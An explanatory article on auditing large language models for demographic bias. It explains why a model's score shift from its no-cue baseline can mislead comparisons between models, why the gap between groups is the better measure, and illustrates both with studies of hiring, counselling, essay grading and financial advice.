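# Why a model's score shift from its own baseline can mislead comparisons of bias between models

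## What is being compared when a model scores people with and without demographic details?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Employers can use one to score applicants by giving it a job description and a résumé, and lenders and hospitals can do the same with loan files and descriptions of patients. Since such a score may decide who gets an interview or a loan, researchers run bias audits to check whether it changes with a person's race, gender or other traits that should have no bearing on the decision. Some audits end by ranking models from least to most biased, and the ranking depends heavily on which score the auditor subtracts from which.

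### How an audit works

The request to the model usually has four parts: a role such as hiring manager, the job requirements, the applicant's material and a rule about the form of the answer. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six forms of answer with four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. They removed three required qualifications from a résumé, or added three desirable ones, and checked whether the verdict moved in the right direction. Among the overall verdicts on a single résumé, the 0–100 score changed correctly most reliably and the shortlist decision least. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Giving each person a separate numerical score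 avoids this order effect and shows differences that a yes or no would hide.

To test for bias, an auditor has the model score the same material twice, first without demographic details and then with a cue added. The cue is a name, label or description that tells the model which demographic group the person belongs to. Economists developed this method on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

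*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tests how models' salary estimates change when a résumé's demographic details change and the rest stays the same. The researchers turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for a woman and one for a man from each of six racial or ethnic groups, all with the same jobs, schooling and skills. Five models, mostly older ones, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average.

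The cue in that study, however, combined a name and pronouns with adjectives, such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. On 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives and phrases and changed only the name, honorific and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, and in one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the original difference, so part of the apparent response to gender was a response to wording. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared several cues for the same groups and found that they led to different conclusions. Because a measured difference depends on the cue, an auditor who compares models has to give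 them all the same one.

### Three points of comparison

A score with a cue means little until the auditor sets it beside another score. There are three candidates for that other score.

One comparison is with the model's score for the same material without demographic details. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put six demographic prefixes in front of clinical cases and compared each answer with the answer to the same case without a prefix. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. That figure measures how often a demographic detail changed the answer, not how often two groups got different answers, because two prefixes can change an answer in the same way.

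Another is the score of a reference group, often white men. The auditor reports how far every other group stands above or below them.

The remaining option is to compare every group with every other group. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gives every profile six names, one each for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. It keeps white men as the reference "only as a reporting convenience" and also computes the difference for every pair. Six groups make fifteen pairs, and a table with one reference group lists only five of them.

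The word "baseline" means different things in different audits. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) uses it for white men. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, use it for prompts that show the applicant's name but don't tell the model to ignore gender. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses it for the model's response to a paraphrased prompt, which shows how much rewording alone changes the answer. The arithmetic below requires a strict definition, in which a baseline is the score a model gives the same material when the prompt contains no demographic cue.

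### Baseline, shift and gap

Write s(g) for the score that a model gives a piece of material under the cue for group g, and s(0) for its baseline. The shift for group g is the movement away from the baseline:

shift(g) = s(g) − s(0)

The gap between groups a and b is the difference between their scores, on the same material and from the same model:

gap(a, b) = s(a) − s(b)

Subtracting one shift from the other makes the baseline disappear:

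shift(a) − shift(b) = [s(a) − s(0)] − [s(b) − s(0)] = s(a) − s(b) = gap(a, b)

The same holds for averages over many résumés, as long as every résumé appears under every cue. An error in the baseline therefore changes every shift by the same amount but doesn't affect the gaps. Likewise, if adding any cue raises all groups' scores by half a point, that half point (the common shift) is included in each shift but cancels out of the gaps.

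Auditors condense these quantities in four usual ways:

- Signed points: the shift or gap in units of the scale, with its plus or minus sign.
- Per cent of baseline: the shift divided by s(0), times 100.
- Standardised: the shift or gap divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread.
- Mean absolute shift: the average size of a model's shifts, with their signs dropped.

Labels also don't reliably show what is being compared. Keita and colleagues have no version without a cue, so their percentages are gaps divided by the female average. Morla and colleagues note that their "mean absolute score difference" is the distance between the highest and lowest of six groups.

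The way scores are summarized can reverse a ranking of models by bias. In this table, which uses made-up figures, two models score the same material from 1 to 10, first with no demographic cue and then with cues for groups X and Y.

| Constructed example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Score with cue X | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Score with cue Y | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Shift for X | +0.6 | +0.2 |
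| Shift for Y | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mean absolute shift | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Gap between X and Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Model A looks almost three times as biased as model B by mean absolute shift, but the gap between the two groups is four times as large in B. A still looks more biased when the average shift is expressed as a percentage of the baseline, at about 6.9% compared with 3.3% for B. Model A raises scores by nearly the same amount for anyone with a demographic cue, so an X applicant and a Y applicant competing for the same job gain little advantage over each other. Model B raises the X applicant's score and lowers the Y applicant's by the same amount. The last row is the relevant one for measuring unequal treatment of X and Y.

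Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, judged Llama 3.3 70B the most racially biased of five models, although its average scores for five groups differed by at most 0.10, while GPT-4o's differed by up to 0.30.

### Why auditors want a baseline

Without a baseline, the gap between two groups' scores doesn't show which score the model changed. A gap of 0.4 between X and Y could arise because the model raised only X by 0.4, lowered only Y by 0.4, or raised X by 0.2 and lowered Y by 0.2.

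Economists faced this problem long before language models. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, objected that research on discrimination took the majority's treatment as the norm and read every difference as a penalty on the minority, when the majority might just as well be favoured. They tested this on exams at Maastricht University in 2012. Students in the first three rows of each block of desks were instructed to write only their ID number on the paper, and the others wrote their names as usual. The seating plan made the two groups comparable. The sample included 1,495 exams and 42 graders.

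Students who shared the grader's nationality scored 0.165 standard deviations higher when the grader could see their names. Students of other nationalities scored about the same whether or not the grader could see their names. The difference by nationality therefore came from graders favouring compatriots, with no sign of a penalty on foreigners. Without the papers graded anonymously, researchers could have measured the difference but not determined whether it came from favouritism or a penalty.

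This reading assumes that graders treated a nameless paper neutrally, and Feld and colleagues took the ways it could fail seriously. Handwriting might give a student away. A missing name might irritate the grader, and four of the 33 graders who answered a survey did report annoyance. The most damaging possibility is that graders guess. Suppose a grader adds e points for a compatriot and takes x points from a foreigner, and a share m of the students are compatriots. A grader who plays the odds will adjust a nameless paper by me − (1 − m)x. The shift for a compatriot with a visible name is then

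e − [me − (1 − m)x] = (1 − m)(e + x)

and the apparent penalty on a foreigner, by the same steps, is m(e + x). Both expressions contain only the sum e + x, which is the gap. The baseline has stopped adding anything about who gained and who lost. Feld and colleagues tested for guessing of this perfectly consistent kind and rejected it, narrowly for nationality (a p-value of 0.053) and more clearly for gender (0.027).

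Auditors also can't assume that a language model treats text without names as neutral. Hoffstedde and colleagues ran Japanese résumés through a privacy filter that replaced each name with a placeholder. The altered résumés conflicted with GPT-4o's content safety filter, and the refusal rate reached 42%. A model may respond to the edit itself as well as to the missing information.

### From white men as the reference to direct pairs

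An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the reference-group design in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. The 2025 version in *PNAS Nexus* covered five models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

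Each résumé carried a single name, so no applicant was scored under two demographic cues. An and colleagues drew names and qualifications at random, and in so large a sample the average quality of the groups should be almost equal. They then used a regression to estimate how each group's scores differed from those of white men, adjusting for the content of the résumés. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 higher for white women and 1.4 lower for Black men.

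Other comparisons of the same data give quite different results. All Black candidates together scored only 0.074 points below all white candidates, because the high scores of Black women offset the low scores of Black men. The widest gap in the study, 0.682 points, is between Black women and Black men, and a list of each group's distance from white men does not show it directly. White men are at zero because the study uses them as the baseline. The study had no nameless résumés, so VoxDev goes beyond the evidence when it calls the result for Black men a "penalty", since GPT-3.5 might instead have raised white men's scores.

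Audits that include newer models have found somewhat different results. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The models answered yes or no to whether to call the applicant. For GPT-3.5, the oldest, the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

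GPT-3.5 also favoured men in this audit, by 1.92 points, but An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The two studies used different prompts, résumés and forms of answer, so even the direction of a gap may differ between tasks.

Most other recent audits of hiring find small gaps or none. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, report ratings that slightly favour women and non-white candidates. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a 1–10 scale across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes to their résumés and found no significant overall effect in four newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixed their tests in advance for hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned contrasts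 remained significant after correction, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The main exception is the salary estimates of Keita and colleagues, which favour men throughout.

The pair counts from Gao and colleagues show the same reversal as models A and B, but in real data. GPT-oss-120b gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of all pairs. These split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 favouring the Black name, and chance could explain the resulting gap of 0.16 points. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs, but they split 193 to 354, and its gap of 0.67 points is statistically significant. GPT-oss-120b would look about five times as biased as Gemma if bias were measured by counting differing answers, but Gemma is more biased when measured by the gap.

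## Does a shift from the baseline mean that groups are treated differently?

A shift is evidence of unequal treatment only if it differs between groups. To measure that difference, an auditor can split each group's shift into a part common to all groups and a part specific to that group.

### Splitting a shift in two

Let c be the average of all the groups' shifts, and d(g) whatever remains for group g:

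shift(g) = c + d(g)

Since c cancels out, the gap depends only on the group-specific parts:

gap(a, b) = d(a) − d(b)

For model A in the example above, c is 0.55 and the group-specific parts, d(g), are +0.05 and −0.05. For model B, c is zero and the group-specific parts are +0.2 and −0.2. The value of c depends on which groups the auditor includes. If model A had a shift of −0.4 for a third group, c would fall to about 0.23 and every d(g) would change, but the gap between X and Y would still be 0.1.

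Real models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added racial labels to questions about gender stereotypes and measured how well ten models picked the less biased answer. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.024 with the label "White" and 0.021 with "Black". Qwen3-8B lost 0.014 with "White" and gained 0.017 with "Black". Llama moved further from its baseline on average, but the difference between the two labels was about ten times as large in Qwen (0.031 against 0.003). Each model answered each question only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

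*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured both the overall shift and the group differences in one experiment. Christian and Mazor took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and wrote each for eight combinations of race and gender. A ninth version left out both and used "they". They recorded the log-odds of "yes" over "no", a scale on which one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Adding race and gender moved the answers of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.34 units on average and those of GPT-4.1 by 3.85, ignoring direction. To test whether groups fared differently, Christian and Mazor predicted each answer from the answer to the ninth version alone, then checked whether including race and gender improved the prediction, which it did for both models.

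The researchers then tried a remedy in which they inserted a redacted copy of the scenario after the full one and told the model to answer as if it had seen only the redacted copy. Race and gender no longer improved the prediction for either model, yet the average distance from the blind answer grew to 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. An auditor who measured bias by that distance would conclude that the remedy had made both models far more biased.

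The regression can miss group effects that vary between scenarios, because it estimates effects that point the same way across them, and opposite effects can cancel out. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 units under the ordinary prompt, but favoured women by 1.95 units when told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender.

### Why any personal detail can move a score

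One cause of a shift is the edit itself. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* points out that clinical audits rarely compare the share of answers that change when a demographic detail is edited with the share that change when the prompt stays the same. *Compared to What?* compares demographic edits with harmless rewording. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. Larger edits changed more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

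This affects shifts from the baseline more than gaps between groups. A prompt with a paragraph about the applicant differs from the baseline by the whole paragraph, while two such prompts for different groups may differ by a single word.

Personal details can also change how a model interprets the task. A model asked to grade an essay may treat it as a request for encouragement if its author is a named 14-year-old. The model might then apply different criteria, or apply the same ones more leniently to authors from every group.

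Another possibility is that the model guesses who the person is, as the Maastricht graders might have done with nameless exams. Its baseline is then a weighted average of the scores it would give each group, with weight p(h) for group h:

s(0) = Σ p(h) s(h)

If the model treats every unlabelled applicant as white, the weight for white is 1. White applicants then have a shift of zero, and every other group's shift is its gap from white applicants. With mixed weights, the weighted average of the shifts, Σ p(g) shift(g), is zero, so if one group's score rises, another's has to fall. This kind of guess therefore can't by itself explain a model that raises every group's score, provided the audit covers all the groups the model might be guessing.

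Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, looked for a default demographic in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated how polite or offensive texts were on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people whose demographics they knew. The models' ratings were 0.14 to 0.22 points closer to those of white raters than to those of Black raters. But all the demographic traits together explained less than 2% of the variation in the distance between model and human ratings, and the researchers found no clear default.

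### The adolescent writing study

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* reports a general rise in scores that a guess can't explain. The study used texts by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 about personal growth and social and emotional experiences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, both now old, scored each text out of 100 under four conditions: alone, with details about the writer, with a marking rubric, and with both.

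Demographic details alone raised scores by 2.22 points overall, and the rubric alone lowered them by 3.04. With both, scores were 0.50 points above the plain condition, which was not a significant difference. The details therefore added about 3.5 points to the rubric-only score, so the rubric did not reduce the shift.

White students gained 1.73 points, Hispanic students 1.75 and mixed-race students 2.16, all statistically significant. Black and Asian students and those in the "other" category showed no significant change. The researchers call the overall rise a leniency effect and suggest that newer models may inflate the scores of marginalised students to appear fair. The results by race don't fit that suggestion well, since white students also gained and Black students had no significant gain.

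The results also don't establish that the models helped white students but not Black students. The three significant gains were all smaller than the overall rise of 2.22 points. If both analyses average the same scores, the Asian, Black and "other" students must together have gained more than 2.22 points on average, although none of their separate results was significant.

### Significant for one group but not another

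A result can miss significance because the effect or the group is small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a group of 400 white students and a group of 40 Black students both gain 1.73 points on average, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 in each group. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is 8/√400 = 0.4 for white students and 8/√40 = 1.26 for Black students. The same gain is therefore 4.3 standard errors from zero for white students, which is clearly significant, but only 1.4 standard errors from zero for Black students, which is not significant.

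Medical statisticians know this mistake well. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed that testing each group separately against its own baseline can produce a false difference between groups up to 50% of the time with two groups and 75% with three, compared with the usual target of 5%. These maximums occur when every group has the same true shift and each test has an even chance of detecting it, so two tests disagree half the time, like two coin tosses. With the six racial categories in the writing study, at least one result would differ from the others in about 97% of such cases.

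The correct test compares the shifts with each other:

z = [shift(a) − shift(b)] / √[SE(a)² + SE(b)²]

Here SE is the standard error of each group's shift, and the formula assumes that the groups contain different people. If the 40 Black students in the example had gained only 0.5 points, the difference of 1.23 would still be less than one standard error (1.33) and could easily be due to chance. A regression can run the same test for all groups at once by testing whether the effect of adding details depends on race. The writing study reports no such test. Groups can also differ when both of their shifts are significant, if one shift is much larger than the other.

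Even a direct test on these data would not compare the groups on the same texts, because each text was labeled only with its own writer's race. If white and Black students wrote different kinds of text, and adding any detail raises the scores of some kinds more than others, the groups' shifts would differ even if the stated race had no effect on the model's scores. To rule this out, an auditor has to score every text under every label. Comparing scores for the same text also makes the test more precise, because differences in how much each text's score responds to any added detail cancel out.

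A companion analysis, *Feedback or Filtering?*, gave the same texts to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview without a rubric. Gemini's scores shifted most from their baseline when it was told about the writer, with an effect size of 1.01 (roughly one standard deviation). But this figure combines all students, so it can't show whether Gemini treated any group differently from another.

This analysis does help explain why scores rose. The models had to justify every score, and two coders per condition sorted the justifications by theme without knowing whether the model had seen identity details. The models stressed emotional insight and connection when they had no identity details, and wrote more about grammar, structure and clarity when they did. The researchers think this emphasis raised scores because most of the students wrote competently. A model's stated reasons may not be what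 produced its score, but the change suggests that the models used different grading criteria when they saw identity details.

### The counselling study

The writing study reports too little detail to calculate gaps, but a larger study of school counselling reports enough to calculate some. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, wrote 900 short student descriptions and asked three questions about each, such as what kind of college to recommend. Each description appeared once with each of 14 demographic labels and once with the neutral "a student". Six models answered on a scale from 1 to 4, giving 243,000 responses. The study defines bias as a shift, the average answer with a label minus the average answer with "a student".

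The table shows three pairs of shifts, averaged over the six models. The last two columns follow from the shifts that Adamczyk and colleagues report.

| Question area and description | Groups compared | Shifts | Mean absolute shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning, label only | Affluent and low-income | +0.39 and −0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Graduation planning, vague and negative | Asian female and African American female | +0.62 and +0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
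| Gifted programme, vague and negative | African American male and Asian female | +0.56 and +0.52 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The mean absolute shift is about half a point in every row of the table, but the gap between groups ranges from 0.04 to almost a full point. When a description gave only the student's social class, the models scored low-income students far lower than affluent ones. When it called the student inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, the models scored every racial group well above "a student", and the size of the increase differed little by race for the pairs in the table.

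Adamczyk and colleagues write that DeepSeek Reasoner 3.2 had "the most distinctive racial bias profile". It raised the scores of all racial groups, including white students, more strongly than the other models did. A model with a large shift common to all groups could still have large, small or zero gaps between them. Calculating a gap requires the shifts of at least two racial groups in points. The discussion of this model gives the shift in points for Hispanic males (+0.28) but describes white students by z-scores (+1.05 for males and +1.08 for females).

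A z-score here is the model's shift minus the average shift across models, divided by the standard deviation across models. Each group has its own average and standard deviation, so subtracting one group's z-score from another's doesn't give the gap between their shifts. For example, if the models' shifts for white males averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, a z-score of 1.05 would mean a shift of about 0.11, which is 0.17 below the shift of 0.28 for Hispanic males. If they averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.17, the same z-score would mean a shift of about 0.28 and no gap.

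Comparing only six models also limits how high a z-score can be. If the mean and standard deviation include the model itself, the maximum is √5, or about 2.24. A model reaches this maximum whenever the other five have identical values, whether its own value is 0.3 points higher or 0.003. DeepSeek Reasoner's most extreme z-score is +2.24, for descriptions with average grades and attendance. This shows that its value was higher than the other models' values, but not by how much.

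The shift behind that z-score, +0.29, is an average across all the demographic groups, so it measures their common shift, and any gaps between groups cancel out. Adamczyk and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that concrete information did not reduce the model's bias.

The study's findings on two other models are easier to interpret. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest negative shifts for low-income and working-class students and the largest positive shift for affluent ones. These shifts are in opposite directions, so they add up to a gap. GPT-5.2 had very small shifts for nearly every group. The gap between two groups can't be larger than the sizes of their shifts combined, so small shifts rule out large gaps in the same averages, though large shifts don't prove that there are any.

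### Irrelevant details as a placebo

"A student" is shorter and vaguer than "a Hispanic male student", so part of the common shift might come from having any description at all. Researchers can check this with a placebo cue, a personal detail that should have no bearing on the answer. If s(p) is the score with a placebo, then

shift(g) = [s(p) − s(0)] + [s(g) − s(p)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding an irrelevant detail, and the second is the further effect of the demographic detail. The gaps between groups don't change, because the placebo score cancels out just as the baseline does.

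Schäfer and colleagues included such a test in their 2024 study. They told the models to rate texts as a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompts instead gave the person's height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and favourite pleasure. All these details described the imagined rater, not the text's author. The table gives the average distance, in either direction, from the rating made without personal details. The placebo column averages over all the placebo prompts.

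| Model and task | Demographic details | Irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In three of four cases, the irrelevant details moved the ratings further than the demographic details did. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic details had the more systematic effect, because it mattered little which zodiac sign or house number they used. Comparing cues with each other is the right way to check whether groups are treated differently, but the evidence for their conclusion is thin. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.21 points for one zodiac sign and 0.29 for another, a gap of 0.08. The gap between men (0.18) and non-binary people (0.29) was not much wider, at 0.11, and the study did not test these differences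 for significance.

Newer studies have refined the method. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* varies a hobby or neighbourhood instead of race and compares groups directly. *Compared to What?* matches each demographic edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. It applies this method to DiscrimEval, a 2023 set of decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters. Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of answering "yes" were 1.00 higher for a Black person than for an otherwise identical white man. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts changed the answers significantly more than the matched paraphrases did.

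This doesn't show that the model treated the groups equally. The DiscrimEval tests compared the size of the changes but not their direction, and paraphrases that push answers up and down at random can produce changes as large as a cue that always pushes the same way. In the study's own test on professional biographies, swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's choice between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Yet when the researchers measured direction, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent effect. Even when a shift is no larger than a placebo's, a signed comparison between groups is needed to show whether there is a gap.

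Gaps between groups also depend on the choice of cue. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) reports that changing the cue can change even the direction of a gap.

### Baselines with and without a conversation

A comparison with the bare baseline becomes less informative as an audit adds more to the prompt. *EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) published the scores that six models gave 40 essays under three conditions. The baseline, which the dataset describes as "model default behavior", has no persona. In the explicit condition, the prompt states a simulated user's age, gender, education and other attributes. In the implicit condition, the prompt includes that user's earlier conversations but doesn't state any attributes. The 200 simulated users are based on real survey respondents.

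The implicit condition adds at least two things to the baseline prompt, hints about the user's background and a long conversation before the essay, so a shift in score could come from either or both. A conversation with no demographic hints would separate their effects, but the dataset doesn't include one. Comparing different users within the implicit condition avoids much of this problem, because every prompt contains a conversation. But the users differ in several attributes at once, so an analyst would still have to separate the effect of gender, for example, from those of age and education. The conversations may also differ in length and subject.

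### When a common shift matters

A shift common to all groups is harmless to fairness between them only if everyone discloses the same kind of information. If only some applicants do, their shifted scores are compared with other applicants' baseline scores, which adds the full shift to the difference between them. In the writing study, a student who gave personal details would have scored an average of 2.22 points higher than an equally good student who didn't.

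Unequal disclosure can even turn a common shift into a difference between groups. Suppose that two groups submit equally good material, and that shares r(a) and r(b) of their members disclose their details. If the model raises everyone who does so by c, the average scores of the groups differ by

[r(a) − r(b)] × c

If disclosing personal details raises a person's score by 2.22 points, and 80% of one group but 30% of another disclose them, the groups' average scores will differ by 1.11 points even though the model responds identically to both. People who expect discrimination may be the ones who withhold their details, and they would then miss the increase.

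The baseline also matters if the aim is for a model to decide as it would have without the information. Christian and Mazor define a fair decision this way, and by that standard a large shift shared by all groups is a failure even if it favours none of them. If a lender's model becomes more likely to approve loans whenever an application mentions race, the lender has a problem even if the model treats all races the same.

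A change in the scoring standard can do harm that average scores don't show. If personal details make a model reward grammar over emotional insight, a student with good grammar moves ahead of one with more insight. If those strengths are unevenly spread across groups, one group will gain on another, even if the model would give each text the same score whichever group label is attached.

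## How does the score a model starts from change the size of its shift?

Two models can respond equally strongly to a cue and still show shifts of different sizes, because the size of a shift depends partly on the baseline. A change of 0.4 points is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. A score near the top of the scale has little room to rise, and a point may be harder to gain there than in the middle. These effects matter because models' baselines for the same material differ widely.

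### How far apart models start

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. The essays came without demographic details about their writers, so these scores are baselines.

Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient model, scoring essays an average of 30 points higher than humans scored the same essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points lower than the humans. The 219-point gap between the two models is more than a fifth of the scale. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how well two graders agree on which essays are better, and it stays the same if one of them takes 100 points off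 every essay.

The human scores came from practice websites that don't identify their graders, so each model's absolute severity is uncertain, but the 219-point difference between models doesn't depend on those scores. Trained people differ far less than models do. On four sets of English essays, the two human graders' average scores were at most 1% of the scale apart, while those of the most lenient and most severe of eleven models were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven graders will usually span a wider range than two, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

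A model's baseline can also change between versions. Average scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest of the five version changes was a drop of 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. An auditor who collected baselines from Sonnet 4.5 and scores with cues from Sonnet 4.6 would find a shift of about −133 for every group, even if the model ignored the cues. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

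Sunkavalli also tested calibrating models on human-scored essays. The simplest method subtracts a model's average error on those essays from all its other scores. Using 100 essays reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error on new essays from 191 points to 160, and using only ten reduced it to 167. Linear equating, which also stretches or shrinks the model's scale, reduced it to 154, but it was not clearly better than subtraction in these data. With a pass mark of 600, the uncalibrated Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human scores. Subtraction cut this to 10% but raised the share of essays it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

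Subtracting a constant brings the models' baselines closer together, but it can't make their shifts comparable. It lowers the baseline and the scores with cues by the same amount, so every shift and gap stays unchanged.

A model's severity also depends on the task. Sunkavalli looked for differential functioning, which here means that a grader is more severe on some kinds of material than on others. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the models' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and Sunkavalli flagged 5 of the 11 models for differential functioning. Asking for one overall score instead of five partial ones changed severity by similar amounts (−0.79 to +0.41) on the same Portuguese essays. Neither set of essays includes demographic data, so the study can't show whether severity differs between groups of writers.

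### Percentages of different baselines

Suppose a cue raises an applicant's score by 0.4 points in two models. This is 10% of the baseline for a model that starts at 4, but 5% for a model that starts at 8. The stricter model looks twice as biased in percentage terms, although both models added the same number of points. The percentages also depend on where the scale begins. If the auditor relabels a 1–10 scale as 0–9, the baselines become 3 and 7, and the same shifts become 13% and 6%.

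Percentages make more sense for money, which has a true zero. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare the financial advice that nine models gave to Indian technology workers. The 39,150 prompts were about starting salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance rates, and each included one of 87 identities, such as a caste, religion, disability or home region. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B.

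These are not percentages of a baseline, because every prompt included an identity. Nair and colleagues compared pairs of identities within the same model and divided the difference by the midpoint of the two answers:

difference = |S(a) − S(b)| / [(S(a) + S(b)) / 2] × 100

If a model suggests ₹10 lakh (a million rupees) for one person and ₹12 lakh for another, the difference is 2/11 of their average, or 18.2%. Dividing by the average gives the same result whichever person comes first, while dividing by one of the answers would not. But the percentage still depends on the level of the answers, so the same ₹2 lakh difference is only 3.9% if the model suggests ₹50 lakh and ₹52 lakh.

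The questions about raises show how much this can matter, because the answers are percentages. Suppose a model's answer is a 10% raise for one engineer earning ₹20 lakh and a 12% raise for another earning the same. By the formula, the answers differ by 18.2%, but the new salaries, ₹22.0 lakh and ₹22.4 lakh, differ by 1.8%. If the raises are 5% and 7%, the formula gives 33.3%, although the salaries are still ₹0.4 lakh apart. Most of the models showed their largest differences on raises, and small denominators may be part of the reason.

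The formula also drops the sign, so it counts erratic answers as well as consistent favouritism. Sarvam 105B had the largest differences, but its ranking of the groups changed almost completely when the question was reworded. Claude Opus 4.7 had a much smaller average difference, 12.0%, but ranked the groups more consistently across profiles and wordings than any other model. People from groups that Opus ranks low may therefore face a more predictable disadvantage than the percentages indicate.

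### Ceilings and floors

Suppose that on a 1–10 scale, a cue for group X would normally add 1.0 point and a cue for group Y would add 0.6. A model with a baseline of 6.0 gives scores of 7.0 and 6.6, a gap of 0.4. A model with a baseline of 9.5 gives both groups the maximum score of 10, so both shifts are 0.5 and the gap disappears.

The top of the scale can also hide part of a model's favouritism. If cue X would add 0.4 points and cue Y would subtract 0.4, a model that starts at 9.8 out of 10 shifts by only +0.2 for X but by the full −0.4 for Y. Most of the gap between X and Y then seems to come from a penalty on Y. Near the bottom of the scale, a severe model has little room to lower a score, so most of the gap can seem to come from favouring X.

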